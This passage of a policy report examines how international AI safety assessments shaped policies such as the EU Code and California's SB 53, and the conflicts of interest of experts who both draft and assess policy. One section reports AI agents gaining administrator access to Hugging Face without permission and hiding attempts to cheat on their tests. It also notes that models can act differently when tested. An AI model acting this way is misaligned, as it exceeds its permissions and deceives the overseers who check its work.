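Experts also had knowledge and opinions before the assessment existed. If Bengio proposed a safeguard to his working group, he might have learned about it while chairing the report, or he might have favoured it for years. The report contributed only in the first case. A researcher could compare what the nine had published before 2024 with what they later put into the Code. A measure they had already proposed can't be credited to the report, but one they had opposed or never mentioned is more likely to have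 come from it.

The drafters' division of work offers another rough test of whether dual-role experts were the main route for the report's influence. Working Group 2 covered identifying and assessing risks, Group 3 covered technical safeguards, and Group 4 covered how companies manage risk internally. If so, the report's traces should be clearest in Bengio and Privitera's Group 3. But the clearest traces, a citation and some shared headings, are in the list of risks, which was mainly Group 2's subject. None of Group 2's three leaders had worked on the January 2025 edition. This is only weak evidence against the dual-role explanation, because all nine put their names to the finished chapter and probably discussed each other's sections.

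The report may also have affected the Code by influencing who drafted it. The AI Office chose the chairs after a call for expressions of interest, according to Sharing4Good's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place*. Having been lead writer of an assessment backed by 30 countries would have strengthened Privitera's application. It would have made less difference to Bengio's, because he was already one of the world's best-known computer scientists. If the report helped someone become a chair, it could have influenced the Code even without that person using any of its findings.

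### Accounts of the drafting

Campos, an outsider, says the Code's approach builds on how industries such as chemicals, aviation and nuclear power manage danger. A company lists the risks, analyses each one, decides whether it is acceptable and, if it isn't, adds safeguards and starts again. SaferAI had already published a framework that combined this cycle with the practices of AI companies, and Campos thinks the Code greatly improved on it. He also mentions the involvement of the research organisations RAND and METR, and more than ten workshops with companies that develop models.

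Campos's account supports a source other than the report for the structure of the safety chapter, and it could be right even though three of the nine leaders had worked on the report. But Campos promotes this kind of risk management for a living, so he has a reason to see it in the Code. He also has some connection to the report. SaferAI reviewed the January 2025 edition, one of its staff led a chapter of the 2026 edition, and Campos was an informal reviewer.

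Interviews with the nine leaders would be more informative if they covered particular measures. The interviewer could ask Privitera when he first thought of a measure, whether anything he read for the report changed his mind about it, and who in the working group objected. She should ask Samwald and Ziosi the same questions, since they had no part in the report. If they independently remembered a colleague bringing in one of the report's findings, their testimony would be stronger evidence than the colleague's own.

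Experts who wrote both an assessment and a policy may have a reason to overstate the assessment's influence, because they want to show that years of work on it were worthwhile. They may also have a reason to understate its influence, to protect it from the charge that it was a draft of the regulations. Notes and dated emails would be less open to either bias.

### The case against dual roles

An expert who helps to write a rule has a stake in its success. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues assess how well companies and governments manage AI risks, and note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary practices into legal requirements. Bengio chaired that edition after helping to draft one of the main examples, the Code. Privitera advised him while the team planned the edition from February to July 2025, when both men were also finishing the Code. The UK government's November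 2025 update to the report then listed Privitera as one of two interim leads for 2026.

If one of the Code's safeguards failed, experts who worked on both the Code and the assessments would have to report the failure of a measure they had helped to write. Nothing suggests that they would hide it. But even honest auditors don't check their own accounting work, because outsiders can't tell whether having done that work affected the audit.

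Dual roles can also make agreement among experts look broader than it is. An official who finds the same advice in the International AI Safety Report, the EU Code, the Singapore Consensus and the UN report might assume that four separate groups reached it, even though Bengio helped to lead or draft all four.

Experts who advocate in public can also mix scientific findings with political judgements. In its release on the UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report, the United Nations quoted Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is a claim about the evidence, but asking for a guarantee implies a view about who should bear the burden of proof. His co-chair, Maria Ressa, said the risks "are too high", which is a political judgement.

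Many readers will see these statements before the report, if they see the report at all. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) has one paragraph describing a finding and three quoting Bengio, Ressa and the UN Secretary-General. A reader who disagrees with the co-chairs might distrust the Panel's evidence, even though the co-chairs didn't write most of it.

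Governments have questioned the independence of the UN Scientific Panel, but not over dual roles. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), reports that states approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against because it thought the UN was exceeding its mandate. Ukraine abstained and alleged a possible conflict of interest because the Russian nominee helped manage a state-owned bank.

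That member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Other members work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. An employee of an AI company has a more obvious financial interest in how governments regulate AI than a professor who once helped to draft a code, but both may find it hard to judge certain policies impartially.

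### Safeguards and the supply of experts

Both assessments have safeguards, which deal with some of these problems better than others. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, members of the UN Scientific Panel must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The UN doesn't review or approve their findings. The EU goes further and publishes the declarations made by members of its own scientific panel, so outsiders can judge any conflicts for themselves.

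The International AI Safety Report lists each contributor's employer. It also notes that one senior adviser contributed before she joined Meta, as it did for Christiano's move to the American institute. But the list of contributors in the January 2025 edition doesn't show that Bengio, Privitera and Schaake were leading work on the Code at the time. Readers who know to look can find this out by comparing the two documents.

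Wide authorship is a stronger protection against one person's bias. The January edition had a 28-person writing group and 32 senior advisers, in addition to the chair, the scientific lead and the lead writer. According to the disclaimer, the report doesn't represent the views of the chair or any other individual, but the chair has "ultimate responsibility" for it. A large team therefore limits his influence without removing it.

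Nominees of governments with very different interests, including China and the United States, commented on the January edition. A chair who slanted the text towards European regulation would have risked objections from several of them. The nominees could have biases of their own, though. Officials and AI companies reviewed drafts, and the writers accepted suggestions they found useful, so the UK government overstates the case when it says there was "no industry or government influence over the content". It would be more accurate to say that neither governments nor companies controlled the content.

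The report's procedures, which the UK government (2024) published at the start of the project, also allow contributors to record dissenting views. The interim edition has a page for "Differing views", but the contents pages of the two full editions list no such section. Any disagreement in those editions therefore has to appear in the main text, where readers can't easily tell who disagreed or how strongly. Britain's representative at the UN asked the new Panel to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to publish its procedures.

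Defenders of dual roles can also argue that there are too few specialists to keep the two jobs separate. Campos says that not many people understand the most advanced AI, and even fewer understand how to manage its risks. The rosters are at least consistent with this. If the AI Office had picked the nine leaders at random from a pool of 288 people that included all 96 of the report's experts, an average of three people would have been on both rosters. This shows only that an overlap of three would need no special explanation in a field of a few hundred people. It doesn't estimate how many experts exist, because the AI Office didn't choose at random.

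The UN had less trouble finding candidates. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places on its Panel. Many of them may not have been qualified, and the Panel covers subjects such as health and education, which have many more experts than the testing of advanced models does. Still, 35 of the 40 members had no formal part in the January 2025 edition, so an assessment can be staffed mostly with other people.

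A stricter rule that excluded everyone who advises governments or companies would remove many of the people who know which questions officials need answered and how models behave in practice. As a compromise, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes allowing no more than three experts with industry ties in each of the Panel's working groups. A similar limit could work for experts who have helped to draft policy.

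An assessment could also list its writers' policy roles next to their employers, and have any section that evaluates a policy led by someone who did not help draft that policy. This would have been easy in January 2025, when only one of the 28 people in the writing group was also leading work on the Code.

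## Why some AI assessments were taken up and others were not

Governments have received four AI assessments since 2024. The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report has the best-documented uptake, mainly because of California. American politics and what its users were doing when it arrived explain more of the difference in uptake between it and the 2026 edition than scientific quality or government backing. Its science wasn't clearly better, and nearly the same countries backed both editions. The UN Scientific Panel has the broadest formal backing, but its preliminary report has been public for only three months.

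### Rating the assessments without looking at the outcome

To avoid circular reasoning, this report bases its ratings on publication dates, lists of backers and expert criticism. The nearest thing to an advance survey of officials is the consultation before the Geneva Dialogue, which received over 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop their own AI skills and infrastructure) first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

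This suggests that the 2026 edition, which covers only risks at the frontier of AI, mattered less to many governments than to researchers and campaigners. But the submissions were about the Dialogue, not the assessment, and a government that wants help with AI may still need to know whether safety tests work.

The interim edition was better timed, since it came out days before ministers met in Seoul to discuss severe risks, but it gave them little to act on. In *Bengio’s landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*, Hemmadi summed up its conclusion by saying that the field was moving very fast in an unclear direction. The January 2025 edition reached a Paris summit whose hosts had other priorities, but it also reached California's working group and the drafters of the EU Code while both were still writing. Before the 2026 summit in India, Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua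 Bengio* that he expected informal coordination there rather than treaties.

On credibility, Bommasani called the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis available for AI policy, but he had helped to write it. The UN report drew sharper criticism. A week after it appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel warns about developers testing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers. They also wanted the report to show where members disagreed. The Panel's mandate is to document disagreements, but its report includes only the statement that "no member endorses every point". The Panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not disclose the amounts or conditions.

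Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so she is hardly an opponent of the idea. But nobody seems to have reviewed all four assessments by one standard, and the same objections might apply to the others. For example, the British government paid for much of the Safety Report's work, and the report also uses evidence from companies.

Legitimacy is hardest to rate because governments want different things from a fair process. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his bloc wanted governments to have some say over the Panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. States agreed to keep technology companies at a distance, yet four of the 40 members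 work mainly for large American ones. Oweke also reports that states didn't want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat, but Tucker and colleagues say it now does.

The table compares these ratings with uptake in each assessment's first eight months, since older assessments have had longer to attract citations.

| Assessment | Salience | Credibility | Legitimacy | Uptake within eight months |
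|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim edition, May 2024 | High for Seoul | Fairly high | Fairly high; the US took part | Named in two Seoul texts and a draft of the EU Code |
| January 2025 edition | Low for Paris; high for California and the EU drafters | High | Fairly high; the US took part | California report, analysis of SB 53, Singapore research priorities |
| February 2026 edition | Low for New Delhi; high for people who design tests | High | Fairly high, except in Washington | UN Scientific Panel's report, updated Singapore priorities, Australian web page |
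| UN preliminary report, July 2026 | Moderate; broad scope, but Geneva had little to decide | Disputed | Broad, but the US objects | No decision traced to it in three months |

These ratings are rough, and anyone who makes them today already knows how the assessments fared. A proper study would use raters who don't.

### One text, different users

The January 2025 edition allows the cleanest comparison. Leaders in Paris and experts in California could read the same text, so its quality can't explain why only the Californians used it. Their governor had asked for evidence, and they were still writing when the edition came out, which supports the idea that salience matters. But four of the Californian authors had also worked on the edition, so personal connections might explain the difference equally well.

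The EU Code is a reason not to rely on the Californian case. Its drafters were also midway through their work, and they included the edition's chair and lead writer. They still moved discrimination off the required list, although the edition described biased outputs as a well-established harm. This is consistent with the framework, which doesn't treat the three qualities as a guarantee of influence.

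People who follow AI governance credit the assessments with more influence than documents can confirm. Participants in an anonymised discussion in July 2026, summarised by Brookings, thought the major assessments had helped international forums converge on a shared set of risks. They also noted that the Safety Report's three categories (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law.

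The remark about China would be important if true, since European and UN documents show little sign of those categories. It would also fit the prediction that governments make more use of assessments they help to produce, because China has backed every edition of the report. But the summary doesn't name the law. To check the remark, a researcher would need the law's Chinese text, its date and earlier drafts, because lawmakers could have taken similar categories from older sources.

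### The American refusal to back the 2026 edition

Bengio confirmed on 3 February 2026, the day the second full edition came out, that the United States had declined to back it. American officials had commented on earlier versions but wouldn't sign the final one. The Commerce Department, which the 2025 edition had named among its supporters, didn't respond to a request for comment, so it was unclear whether the administration disliked the content or was simply withdrawing from international projects.

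The second explanation has more evidence behind it. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, American diplomats strongly opposed all multilateral AI governance at a Security Council debate before the UN Scientific Panel had any members. The comments that officials sent to the report's writers would be better evidence. If officials mostly used them to dispute findings, the report's content may have mattered after all.

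The refusal had little practical effect on the report. The secretariat was in Britain and Canada. China and the EU kept their names on the edition, and the summit in India went ahead. The UN Scientific Panel cited the edition five months later. Bengio expressed regret about the consensus, which he said was better the more countries joined it.

The American government then began to address some of the problems the report describes. In May the Commerce Department's testing center announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models. Brookings points out that the order doesn't specify what tests officials should run in that time. CSIS attributes the administration's new interest in safety to Anthropic's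 Mythos model. Evidently, a government can decline to endorse an assessment and still have its own reasons to act on the problems it describes.

### The vote on the UN Scientific Panel

Nine days after the edition came out, the General Assembly voted on the Panel's 40 members. The United States requested a recorded vote. According to the UN record, 117 states voted in favour, including US allies in Europe and Asia as well as Russia and China. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states didn't vote, so the 117 made up about 61% of the UN's 193 members.

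Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", Newsday reported. She said her country wouldn't cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Better science could not have met those objections. But she also complained that the selection of the Panel was not transparent, which the UN could have addressed. Secretary-General António Guterres answered that he had chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review by three UN bodies. One of the three was the digital technology office that now houses the Panel's secretariat, so the review's independence is open to question.

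Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained over its Russian member. The developing countries' bloc regretted that anyone had called a vote at all.

Several governments also said what they expected of the Panel. Britain's representative argued that governments would use its reports widely only if they trusted its independence, rigour and openness to different views. The EU also stressed independence. China wanted capacity-building to be a core issue, and Iran asked the Panel to listen to developing countries. Because governments made these statements before the Panel had written anything, a researcher could check in 2027 whether the statements matched how governments used its reports, for example whether China made less use of a report with little on capacity-building.

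The United States opposed the Panel but still attended the meeting that the Panel was meant to inform, held in Geneva in July. A White House adviser spoke there, mostly about economic growth and the adoption of AI. Two of the Panel's members are American academics, but they serve in a personal capacity, so their membership doesn't show that the US government feels represented.

### Changes of government

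The strongest alternative to the framework is that governments change their AI policies when their politics change, whatever the assessments contain. The January 2025 edition came out nine days after Donald Trump returned to office. At the Paris summit two weeks later, Vice President JD Vance said he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a Times report that the Americans had wanted a statement with no mention of existential risk, environmental effects or the UN. The United States didn't sign the final statement, which welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and mentioned the UN Scientific Panel.

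American support for the assessment declined between 2024 and 2026 even as the evidence of danger grew stronger, which suggests that better evidence was not enough to secure support. Bengio told Transformer in February 2026 that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Lawfare describes a similar shift in the G7, from early enthusiasm about AI to concern about safety and then back to messages about prosperity.

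A new government makes a difference only if it wants something different from the old one. In Britain, for example, Labour replaced the Conservative government in July 2024 and kept funding the report its predecessor had commissioned. In the press release for the 2026 edition, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a Labour minister praised the report as a basis for the right decisions.

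The framework could still explain the change in American policy if the new administration saw international bodies as less legitimate, since legitimacy depends on how users see an assessment body. But inferring that loss of legitimacy from the policy change would be circular. The American statements at the UN are better evidence, because they concern who should have authority over AI and came before the Panel's report. They also suggest that legitimacy in this case depended mostly on political beliefs that the assessors couldn't influence.

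### Incidents and focusing events

Another rival explanation is that governments respond to events. The American political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that a policy usually changes when three things come together: people recognise a problem, someone has a workable proposal, and the political mood is favourable. Thomas Birkland later studied what he called focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal a danger of greater harm, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time.

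The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 is a classic example of an accident breaking a political deadlock. The US Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and proposals for a law already existed. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after the tanker ran aground in Alaska.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They gained administrator access without permission and concealed attempts to cheat on their tests.

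The responses refer more clearly to events than to assessments. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an international appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It opens by mentioning capable AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries backed it at the launch, according to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), although dpa-AFX counted 22 countries. The British parliamentary committee on human rights also cited the OpenAI incident when it called for an AI law that month.

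The incident didn't move every government. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) reports that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and contrasts this with the position of Xi Jinping, China's leader. Kingdon would say the political conditions in Washington weren't right. As a focusing event, the incident also can't explain the Seoul texts, the EU Code or SB 53, which all came before that summer.

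### When the incident shapes the assessment

The UN Scientific Panel also responded to the incident. After its July report, it had planned short briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work, but the first one it released was about Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief on the same day as the Nordic leaders' appeal. The brief's publication therefore can't have prompted the appeal, though some leaders' advisers may have seen the brief in advance.

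The brief was much better timed than the Panel's first report, since world leaders were in New York and discussing the incident. But the Panel released it as an unedited advance version, and Oweke notes that the Panel's short briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, which reflects a familiar trade-off between salience and credibility.

The announcement warned that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", but it also explained that the brief separates what the incident showed from what might happen later and doesn't predict a severe loss of control. At an event that day, covered in The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, several members asked people to discuss AI risk in less apocalyptic terms. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate.

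### Assessments as preparation

Assessments could also prepare ideas that governments adopt only after something goes wrong. One possible example is the Nordic appeal's call to explore an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses "capability thresholds". Ministers at Seoul had planned to work on such thresholds, but the Paris statement dropped the plan. The proposal had lost political support and came back after a dramatic event, much as Kingdon would expect.

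However, that proposal came from companies and governments. The assessments avoid recommendations, so they are better placed to shape how officials understand a problem than to give them something to adopt. The Panel's account of the Hugging Face breach shows why this could matter. The most obvious reading is that OpenAI neglected basic security, and an official who accepts it will want stricter security rules. The more worrying reading is that current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals and hide what they do, which would call for rules about training. Officials may be more likely to accept this second reading if they have already read in the 2026 edition that models can behave differently when tested.

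Researchers could test this because governments learned about the incident at about the same time. If the assessments had prepared officials, governments whose officials had worked on one should respond with more specific measures than similar governments without that experience. Researchers could start with the 20 countries behind the appeal, one of which, Estonia, co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue. They could check how many of the others had a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel, then compare them with similar countries that didn't join.

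### How the predictions fared

No one has found a government that changed a binding rule because of an assessment it had publicly dismissed, but the prediction that none would has barely been tested. The closest case is a US order from June 2026, when, according to Tucker and colleagues, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide, then reversed the decision after 18 days. Nothing suggests that officials relied on the 2026 edition. If they had, the order would be close to an exception, but not a clear one, because the administration had declined to back that edition without publicly rejecting its findings.

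Evidence is mixed for the prediction that findings are, on average, taken up more when they bear on a pending decision. California fits the prediction, but the third draft of the EU Code does not. Two cases are too few to confirm or refute a claim about an average.

Governments don't always support the assessments they take part in. American officials commented on the 2026 edition before their government refused to sign. It is still unclear whether taking part makes a government more likely to use an assessment. The UN Scientific Panel includes nationals of countries with little presence in earlier AI assessments, such as Senegal and Saint Kitts and Nevis, so those governments' next AI policies could offer some evidence.

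If the framework is right, trust in an assessment should have led at least one government to change a policy in a direction it had resisted. This prediction would best distinguish the framework from an explanation based on interests, but there is no clear case of it. Gavin Newsom comes closest, because he vetoed one AI safety bill and later signed another, after his experts had drawn on the January 2025 edition. But the second bill was much weaker, and he had said when he vetoed the first that he wanted to act.

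More evidence about these four assessments won't fully explain why some were taken up and others were not. If each of the three qualities can be high or low, and a government can be friendly or hostile, there are sixteen possible combinations, and four assessments can cover at most four of them. Researchers would learn more by comparing the many governments that received each assessment, particularly those that faced similar decisions under similar political conditions.
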